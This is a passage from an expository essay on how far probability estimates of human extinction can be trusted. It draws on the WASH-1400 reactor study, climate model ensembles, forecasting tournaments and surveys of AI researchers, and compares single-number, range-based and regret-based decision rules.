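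The modeller's objection has some merit when confidence is low. With 30% confidence in a 2% model, the forecaster can reach any total from 0.6% to 70.6% by choosing *q*. The 14.6% is then mostly the forecaster's opinion about extinction, with a small contribution from the model, so nobody should cite it as the model's result.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers have faced this problem with much better data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, estimated how often American reactors would suffer a core melt, in which the uranium fuel overheats and melts. No commercial reactor of the type in question had ever had one, so the analysts estimated the frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves, pipes and operators. They combined these rates using event trees, which follow an initial fault forward through its possible consequences,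 and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its causes.

After three years of work and about four million dollars, the Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty factor of five in each direction, or a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. The study acknowledged that nobody could prove it had considered every possible accident, but judged it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

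According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, no regulatory report had ever been received more harshly than that study. The Commission asked outside experts to review it, and Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but not the numbers. They found some reasons to think the estimate was too high. For example, it didn't allow for operators improvising in an emergency. They also found reasons to think it was too low, such as its weak treatment of single causes that disable several systems at once. They couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low overall, but they were certain that the error bands, a factor of five, were too narrow, because the data were sparse and some of the statistics were wrong. They couldn't say how wide the bands should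 be.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. People who disagreed about how dangerous reactors were could still agree that the study had claimed too much precision.

In January 1979, the Commission's chairman told Congress that the Commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It still wanted its staff to use the method more widely, for example to compare the importance of different accident sequences. About ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

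That accident alone is weak evidence about whether 1 in 20,000 was right. American reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 4,000 years by 2012, and at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time would be 18%.

The worldwide record looks worse for the study, because the following rates are all above the top of its range. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. Counting the three melted reactors at Fukushima as one accident reduces that to about 1 in 2,500. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated 1 in 3,704, and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents.

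This comparison is imperfect because WASH-1400 covered American water-cooled reactors, whereas the worldwide figures include Chernobyl, which had a very different Soviet design. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives a historical rate similar to Raju's but argues that the actual risk is significantly lower. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* partly to answer critics who contrasted low model estimates with the worldwide record, and they report that one of the regulator's commissioners thought the contrast oversimplified. The worldwide record therefore can't show that 1 in 20,000 was wrong for the reactors in the study, but it does show that applying the figure to reactors in general would have been misleading.

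Raju uses Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators to show how such calculations go wrong. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a year and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. A model can have an accurate failure rate for every generator and still be wrong by many orders of magnitude because it omits an event that can disable many of them together.

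The reactor analysts had test results and operating records for many of their components, and their error band of a factor of five was still too narrow. A model of human extinction is based on hardly any such data, so a narrow error band around its estimate deserves much more suspicion.

### Averaging several models

Instead of trusting one model, a forecaster can build several and average them. Lewis and colleagues give the standard formula:

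$$P=\sum_M P(M)\,Q(M)$$

Here *P*(*M*) is the probability of failure according to model *M*, and *Q*(*M*) is the probability that *M* is the right model. They add that *Q*(*M*) can only be a subjective judgement, and that the formula is valid only if the models are exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them must be right.

WASH-1400 shows what can happen when a team has only two models and nobody believes either. The analysts wanted the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. Each rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred causes the other two to fail, it is one in a million. The analysts took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that an equally arbitrary assumption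 leads to the ordinary average, which is about 500 times higher, and wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They would have preferred bounds instead of a single number.

Averaging can still be useful when the models make different mistakes. If one modeller overestimates the speed of recovery after a collapse and another underestimates it, their errors partly cancel. Averaging also keeps the forecaster from relying entirely on one doubtful choice. If she can't decide whether to include permanent stagnation in the two-rate model, she can give the two results, 25% and 17%, equal weight and get 21%.

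Averaging several models can't repair an omission they all share. Suppose three models give extinction risks of 5%, 20% and 35%, and all of them leave out a danger that would independently add a 10% chance of extinction. Their equally weighted average is 20%, but it would have been 28% if each modeller had included the danger. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because an average can't fall outside the range of the models' estimates. The forecaster has to add a "none of these" option with its own probability and its own extinction risk, *q*, and so still has to make the guess that averaging seemed to avoid.

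Agreement between arguments is also less reassuring when they share an omission. Suppose three arguments for the same conclusion each have a 30% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is only 2.7%. Now suppose that 10 percentage points of each argument's 30% come from one assumption that all three share. The chance that all three fail is then about 11%, and adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption can't bring it below 10%.

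Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of the LHC for using several arguments in this way. The analysis argued that black holes should evaporate almost at once, and added further arguments in case they did not. One was that stable black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe. This argument protects against error much better than a second calculation of how fast black holes evaporate would, because the observed ages of stars don't depend on the theory of evaporation.

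### Ensembles of climate models

Climate scientists have more experience than anyone else in comparing large models of a single world. Research groups in many countries run the same emissions scenario through their own models and pool the results in an ensemble. If 90% of the models project warming of between 2 and 4°C, it does not follow that there is a 90% probability of warming in that range.

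Many climate scientists and philosophers of science reject that inference because the models aren't a random sample of all possible models. Each group built the best model it could with the money and computers it had, and the ensemble contains whatever the groups submitted. Suppose two models out of ten warm by more than 4°C. If the group behind one of them submits four slightly different versions of it, the share above 4°C rises from 20% to 43% (six out of 14), even though nobody has learned anything new about the climate.

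Climate modeling groups also borrow code from one another, rely on the same published research and compare their results with the same observations. All their models have to approximate clouds too small for their grids to represent. Twenty models that agree may therefore provide much less evidence than 20 independent measurements, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

Varying the parameters of one model doesn't solve this either. In 2005, David Stainforth and colleagues published more than 2,000 simulations from a single climate model run with different parameter settings. The eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from less than 2°C to more than 11°C. The share of runs near any temperature depended on which settings the researchers had chosen to try, so it was not the probability of that temperature. Stainforth and others later argued that it is better to treat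 the spread of such a set of simulations as a minimum for the uncertainty, since further models could widen the range.

A model's probability can serve as the overall probability only until other evidence comes in. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, although the latest models ran from 1.8 to 5.6°C. Instead of counting models, the panel combined what scientists know about the physical processes with temperature records since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates. Together, these made the highest values hard to believe.

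Someone who pools models of civilisation's future can make the same mistake of treating the share of models with an outcome as the probability of that outcome, and there is no record of earlier extinctions to correct it. For instance, civilisation always collapses in seven of Blanco and colleagues' ten scenarios, but this doesn't mean it has a 70% chance of collapsing.

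## Whether the odds can be tested

If one model puts the probability of extinction this century at 2% and another at 20%, waiting to see what happens will barely help us choose between them. The models put the probability of survival to 2100 at 98% and 80%, so someone who started out thinking them equally likely to be right, and then survived, would put 55% on the more optimistic one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extinction can follow a low estimate of the risk and survival can follow a high one.

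Evidence for the odds therefore has to come from another source. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no such source exists for AI.

### The case against the numbers

Most risk estimates come from counting a set of similar events, which forecasters call a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is good enough for selling insurance. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

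A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Physicists can also estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and government, for which no comparable theory exists.

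That leaves personal judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, just as it wouldn't persuade us to believe a forecaster who said aliens would land within a year. They add that we can't tell from scores whether someone overestimates rare events, and that forecasts for 2100 take too long to check. They conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities, though whether policy needs a number at all is a separate question.

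Their argument is about AI, but its premises apply just as well to the two-rate model. Nobody has a collection of civilisations from which to count *h*, or a theory from which to derive *g*. The analogies are probably of some use, since even a poor one can make some answers less plausible. But we can't use them to determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%, which is the kind of question people want the models to answer.

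### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The claim about scores is mathematical, so we can check it. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability she gave to what happened. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

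| Forecast | Logarithmic penalty, no event | Logarithmic penalty, event | Brier penalty, no event | Brier penalty, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

If the true risk of extinction is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1% is too high by a factor of 10,000. Yet her penalty will almost always be only about 0.01 under the logarithmic score, or 0.0001 under the Brier score. She could easily offset that with slightly better forecasts of everyday events.

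Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same except that it never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

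If G's minimum is ε, F's average advantage per question, *d*, is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε³/3 under the Brier rule. At 1%, those are 0.000025 and 0.00000033. Luck makes each forecaster's score vary far more than that from question to question, with a variance σ² of about 0.25 under the logarithmic rule and 0.04 under the Brier rule. The number of questions each has to answer is roughly

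$$N\approx\frac{2\times1.645^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

which comes to about 2 billion and 2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they kept only the powers of ε and dropped the constants.

The numbers are this large partly because F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get an easier set. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. If F and G answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on those with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule.

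The thought experiment also gives G a very small fault. On only one question in a hundred, G forecasts 1% when the true probability averages 0.5%, so those forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of two. Suppose instead that every question is about an event with a true probability of one in a million, and G forecasts 1% each time. If G's forecasts were right, about three events would be expected in 300 independent questions, and the chance of none occurring would be only 5%. A few hundred questions can therefore reveal a huge overestimate, but showing that a forecast of one in 10,000 was too high would take about 30,000 questions.

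So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such overestimates undetectable. But nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble extinction by AI, and their argument depends mostly on this lack of a reference class.

They also suspect that scoring rules lead forecasters to give higher probabilities. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule, so someone who is unsure may prefer the high end of her range. But her expected score under both rules is best if she reports the mean of her range, as they acknowledge in a note. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, her best report is about 0.5%, which is also the probability she ought to hold because it is the arithmetic mean of the two possibilities.

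### Hickman's reply

Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people predict the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor write of policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which readers can interpret very differently. Hickman argues that when people give probabilities, their claims are clearer, and others can see how their views change and hold them to account.

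In one of her examples, an optimist puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at 10%. The optimist sees a 1% chance of a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day, and the pessimist sees an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the optimist might raise the estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand, while the pessimist might go only to 10.2%.

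The optimist's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it give a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times her total. To keep her total at one in a million, she could put the chance of extinction after the attack at no more than one in 10,000. This error somewhat helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the optimist had only said "very unlikely". Correcting it would make her beliefs coherent, but they could still be inaccurate.

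Hickman also describes a Metaculus question from December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The site's combined forecast rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers published confident predictions that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This case reflects well on forecasting unusual events, but the forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and had earlier invasions to compare with.

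Most of her reply is about whether numbers are useful, and it doesn't supply the missing reference class or theory. But she does address the premise about skill, arguing that if progress in AI consistently surprises some people, we should trust them less about where it leads. A tournament held in 2022 has since made it possible to test this.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts for 2100 couldn't be scored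 in time to award prizes, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-term forecasts.

The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

Months of argument hardly changed these views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear that they would soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how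 worried everyone else was.

### A survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks more broadly how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The group ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, the month of a public dispute over whether AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median was 5% in the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers. The writer Richard Hanania gives the quartiles for the latest survey.

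| Group | Outcome | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 1% | 10% | 25% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it includes futures in which people survive without power and has no deadline. The 10% isn't a forecast of extinction alone.

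AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,052 replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Because the response rate was 10%, the result could be quite wrong if worried researchers were more willing to answer. Korzekwa and coauthors looked for participation bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups replied at similar rates. That is reassuring, but the worried members of each group may still have replied more often than the others.

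Estimates can depend a lot on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard of people who had come to hear about the subject. Their median answer before the event was about 50%. Self-selection may not explain the whole difference from the 2023 survey, because the Harvard audience answered a slightly reworded question more than two years later.

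The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team couldn't fully explain the gap, although differences in definition may account for part of it. It is hard to believe that the researchers based these answers on detailed models of the future, and the extinction estimates probably aren't based on such models either.

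### What disagreement shows

Disagreement this wide shows that the available evidence doesn't lead informed people to the same answer, even after months of paid debate, so being an AI expert or a superforecaster is not enough to make someone's estimate reliable. The risk could still be large, the right answer may not lie in the middle, and some estimates may be better supported than others.

Some of the disagreement may also be about how governments will respond to the danger. Two forecasters who agree completely about what AI would do if nobody restrained it might still say 1% and 20%, because only the first expects governments to step in before anything terrible happens. A modeller can separate these views by asking each forecaster for the risk with and without government action.

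Agreement alone wouldn't prove much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. But the models had probably learned from similar texts, including published surveys, so their answers were not independent.

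### Testing parts of a model

An explicit model is easier to test than a bare opinion because it usually also predicts outcomes that would come before extinction or prosperity. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the tournament's forecasters mostly did not use quantitative models, so there is less to check in their written reasons.

In Bologna and Aquino's deforestation model, for example, energy consumption doubles every two years except during periods of stagnation. The model assumes one year of stagnation for every four years of growth on average, so consumption should have grown about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. It has grown far less than that, so we can reject this part of the model without knowing whether civilisation will collapse.

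Modellers can also fit a model to part of the historical record and see how well it predicts the rest. A good fit is the strongest evidence for a model when rival models would have fitted badly. In Dolgonosov's climate model, parameter values that lead to survival fit the past about as well as values that lead to extinction, so the fit does little to show which outcome is more likely.

Near misses are sometimes more informative. Suppose a modeller thinks that extinction happens only when people fail to contain a crisis, and that they fail one time in ten. For *h* to be 1% a year, crises must occur in about 10% of years. Thirty years without a crisis would then have a probability of only 4%, so observing such a period would be a good reason to change the model.

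A modeller can know the crisis rate very well and still have little idea of the extinction rate, because it is much harder to learn how often people fail to contain a crisis. Even if they have contained ten crises out of ten, their chance of failing each time could be as high as 26%. Above that, ten successes in a row would be less than 5% likely. With crises in 10% of years, the extinction rate *h* could then be anywhere from almost zero to 2.6% a year.

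### Forecasts that have already resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
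| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups instead overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. On average, individual forecasters did worse than simple rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend.

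These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who gives the extinction estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. They reasoned that trained forecasters tend to predict better than specialists, but on these questions the superforecasters did no better, and on AI they did worse.

Hickman's suggestion doesn't get much support either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried than the others, so we can't use their record to decide which extinction estimate to believe. But the comparison used only 38 questions, many of them about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so it could have missed a weak relationship.

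Even a perfect record of forecasting AI benchmark results would test only part of an extinction forecast. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving extremely powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and extinction a 0.76% chance if it does. If rapid progress convinced her that powerful AI was certain to arrive by then, her estimate would double to 0.76%, still only about a quarter of the AI experts' median. Most of the remaining disagreement would be about what happens after powerful AI arrives, which benchmark results can't test.

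Questions about actual harm come closer to testing the odds. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Such events could show whose picture of AI's dangers is more accurate, years before 2100. But extinction would mean about 160 million times as many deaths as the survey's threshold of 50, and a forecaster who is right about smaller disasters could still be wrong about whether any of them would grow that large.

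### What survival so far can show

Humanity's own history is perhaps the longest test of the odds of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. The table gives the highest constant yearly risk of extinction that would have left at least a 5% chance of surviving that long.

| Period of exposure | Years survived | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 200,000 | 0.0015% |
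| Nuclear weapons since 1945 | 81 | 3.6% |
| AI chatbots since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 4 | 53% |
| A technology that doesn't exist yet | 0 | No limit |

The first row is quite strong evidence that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers are unlikely to kill everyone in the next century. It is somewhat weaker than it looks, because nobody could have survived to record a history that ended in extinction. It also doesn't apply to dangers that didn't exist for most of those 200,000 years.

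Survival since 1945 tells us little about the risk of human extinction from nuclear weapons. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, humanity had a 44% chance of lasting 81 years, and at 0.01% it had a 99% chance. Someone who considered these two rates equally likely in 1945 should now give the higher one a 31% probability. That is a substantial drop from 50%, but it doesn't rule out the higher rate, which would probably lead to extinction within a few centuries.

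For AI, the length of our record of survival depends on when the danger begins. If no existing system could kill everyone, people would have survived until now however dangerous later systems turn out to be. In that case, our survival so far is equally likely whether the forecast of extinction is 0.01% or 50%, so it isn't evidence for either.

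## Whether to use one probability, a range or none

Even if we can't determine from humanity's survival so far or anyone's forecasting record whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 20%, governments still have to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Some philosophers and decision analysts would base that decision on a single probability, however weak the evidence. Others would use a range, and a third group would compare the options across many models without assigning probabilities to the models.

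A simple purchase is enough to compare these views. A safeguard costs *C* and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss *L*. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of *pL*, so it is worth buying when

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the safeguard costs 8 billion dollars and the loss would be 100 billion. The threshold is then 8%, or 16% if the safeguard works only half the time. For extinction, someone would also have to put a value on *L*, which is much harder than pricing a safeguard.

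| Range of *p* | Expected loss without the safeguard | Using one probability | Using a range | Using no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 10 to 30 billion | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 0.1% to 5% | 0.1 to 5 billion | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 1% to 20% | 1 to 20 billion | Depends on the distribution | Depends on the decision rule | Depends on the models included |

If the whole range is on one side of 8%, the government doesn't need to know the risk more precisely. The views differ only when the range straddles 8%.

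### The case for one number

The government will either buy the safeguard or not. If it pays 8 billion dollars, it behaves as though *p* were at least 8%. A single purchase shows little more than this lower bound. But a government that would pay 6 billion dollars but not 7 billion behaves as though *p* were between 6% and 7%, even if its officials insist that nobody can quantify the risk. People who favour a single probability think it is better to write the number down, so that others can criticise it and officials can use the same one next time.

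In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) goes further, arguing that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. He imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. In Bet A, she loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. In Bet B, she wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. She knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H in between. If she takes both bets, she makes 5 dollars whether or not H is true.

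If she has a single probability for H, she will take at least one of the bets, because Bet A has a positive expected value at any probability below 60% and Bet B at any probability above 40%. If her probability is instead a range from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other, so most rules for choosing with ranges permit her to refuse it. She may then refuse both and give up a guaranteed 5 dollars. Elga thinks this is plainly irrational, though he admits he has no further argument for someone who disagrees.

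Similarly, a government using a range from 1% to 20% could refuse to buy a safeguard for 3 billion dollars in January because *p* may be below 3%. In February, having learned nothing new, it could buy the same safeguard for 15 billion because *p* may be above 15%. Each choice is defensible by itself, but no single probability would justify both, and the government pays 12 billion dollars more than it would have in January.

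The usual complaint about single probabilities is false precision. If a modeller uses a uniform distribution between 1% and 20%, the average is 10.5%, and the government should buy the safeguard for 8 billion. If she uses a log-uniform distribution over the same range, the average is 6.3%, and the government should not buy it. When she has no evidence for either distribution, the decision depends on an arbitrary choice, and an official who sees only "6.3%" cannot know this.

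Elga, unlike Kaplan and Garrick, allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different precise probabilities. A defender of single probabilities can add that stronger evidence makes a probability harder to change. One forecaster may say 10% because a disaster occurred in 100 of 1,000 similar cases, and another because she is guessing. Both should pay the same for the safeguard today, but one more disaster would hardly affect the first forecast and might change the second a lot. This is a good answer, but it means that a forecaster should also report how easily her number would change.

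### The case for a range

Elga also gives an example of evidence that seems too weak to support any number. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How probable is it that the next object will be toothpaste? There are no statistics about such people, and the principle of indifference doesn't apply. It seems wrong to insist on 54% rather than 18%, and more computing power wouldn't help us choose between them.

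The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that we should respond to such evidence by keeping every probability function it doesn't rule out. The statistician Peter Walley likewise thought that people with little information should have imprecise probabilities. On this view, "between 1% and 20%" is a complete and honest answer, and anyone who narrows it to 6.3% is inventing the extra precision.

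Strictly, the belief is a set of probability distributions, and the range only summarises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* warns that such summaries leave out information, which can matter a great deal for decisions. In the two-rate model with *g* at 3% a year and *h* anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, halving *h* gives a probability of extinction between 1.6% and 62.5%, while raising *g* by a third instead gives one between 2.4% and 71.4%. Halving *h* lowers the risk more whatever the rates are, as we saw earlier, so someone who keeps the whole set knows it is the better policy. The ranges alone might suggest that we can't choose between the policies, because they overlap almost completely.

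A modeller who uses a range still has to make an arbitrary choice about which distributions to include, because a set wide enough to avoid that choice can prevent her from learning anything from evidence. She updates each distribution in the set separately. In the earlier example, nuclear weapons carry a yearly extinction risk of either 1% or 0.01%. Suppose that in 1945 she gives the higher rate every probability between 20% and 80%. After 81 years of survival, her range is 10% to 64%. If she had instead started with every probability between 0 and 100%, she would still have that full range today, because some distributions in her set gave the higher rate a probability so close to 100% that 81 years of survival barely lowered it.

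Suppose she settles on 1% to 20%. Whether the government should buy the safeguard then depends on its rule for choosing. Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is best according to at least one distribution in the set, subject to some further conditions, so it may permit both buying and refusing. Critics call this indecision. Others have proposed choosing the option with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution. Under this rule the government should buy, because buying loses 8 billion dollars under every distribution, while refusing has an expected loss of up to 20 billion. The answer is clear, but it depends entirely on the top of the range. If the modeller lowered the top from 20% to 7%, the government should refuse.

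The government could also act on the midpoint of the range, 10.5%. Elga objects that evidence too weak to justify an exact probability can hardly justify an exact price. A more practical problem is that the midpoints for different outcomes may not add up to 100%. Suppose a government takes three models seriously. One gives extinction a 60% chance, another gives stagnation 60%, and the third gives prosperity 60%. Each gives the other two outcomes 20% apiece. The range for every outcome is then 20% to 60%, so the three midpoints are 40% each and add up to 120%. In an erratum to his paper, Elga accepts another philosopher's related criticism that people who follow the midpoint rule may not bet like anyone with precise probabilities.

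### Consistent choices without a single number

Defenders of ranges have suggested several ways to stop people from refusing both bets, and Elga rejects them all. One proposal is that refusing Bet A narrows the range to between 60% and 80%, which makes Bet B attractive. But by the same reasoning, someone who chose to wear a rain poncho would have to become more confident that it will rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

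Another suggestion is that a person who refuses Bet A should plan to accept Bet B, or should at least regard refusing both as irrational. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. When someone offers her Bet B, she could win or lose the same amounts whether or not she refused Bet A. Her beliefs about the rain are also the same, so he can't see why her earlier choice should affect what is rational now.

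Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets and thought it too rigid to demand that probability judgements stay the same over time. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga has not established his conclusion.

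A government has better reasons than Sally to take account of its earlier choices, since companies and other governments rely on it to be predictable. It could use 8% as a working figure for all its spending on one danger and review the figure every two years. The 8% would be a convention that helps officials act consistently, so the government could still report that the evidence supports anything from 1% to 20%. Elga might say that this gives up the freedom that made ranges attractive. Still, it seems to give the government most of what each side wants, even if it doesn't settle what a perfectly rational person would believe.

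### Choosing without weights

In a 2003 book for RAND, an American research organisation, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed a method for deep uncertainty, their term for when people can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Analysts try each option in many plausible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them, instead of predicting the future and choosing the best option for it.

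We can judge an option by its regret, the difference between its result and that of the best option in the same future. Suppose the government can also buy a partial safeguard that costs 2 billion dollars and halves the probability of the catastrophe. Three models give that probability as 1%, 5% and 20%. The table gives the expected regret in billions of dollars.

| Option | 1% model | 5% model | 20% model | Largest regret |
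|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Partial safeguard | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Full safeguard | 7 | 3.5 | 0 | 7 |

The partial safeguard is best only in the 5% model, but it is never very bad. A government that wants to avoid large regrets can choose it without deciding how probable each model is. This is the method's main attraction, especially if officials would otherwise spend years arguing about probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, could also accept the method.

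The analysts still affect the result by choosing which models to include. If they add one with a 60% risk, the maximum regret for the partial safeguard rises to 24 billion dollars, and the full safeguard becomes the best choice. If they leave out the 20% model, doing nothing has the smallest maximum regret. Leaving a model out has the same effect as giving it zero weight. Counting the models in which an option does well doesn't avoid the problem either, because it weights each model equally.

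Defenders of the method can reply that analysts should report the probabilities at which the best option changes, and let others judge how probable the catastrophe is. In this example, the government should do nothing if *p* is below 4%, buy the partial safeguard between 4% and 12%, and buy the full one above 12%. These thresholds don't depend on which models the analysts included. Officials would still have to judge the probability, but only precisely enough to choose among the three ranges.

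Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach to forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. Language models drafted most of their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The report compares AI forecasts with the scenarios of defence planners, who prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

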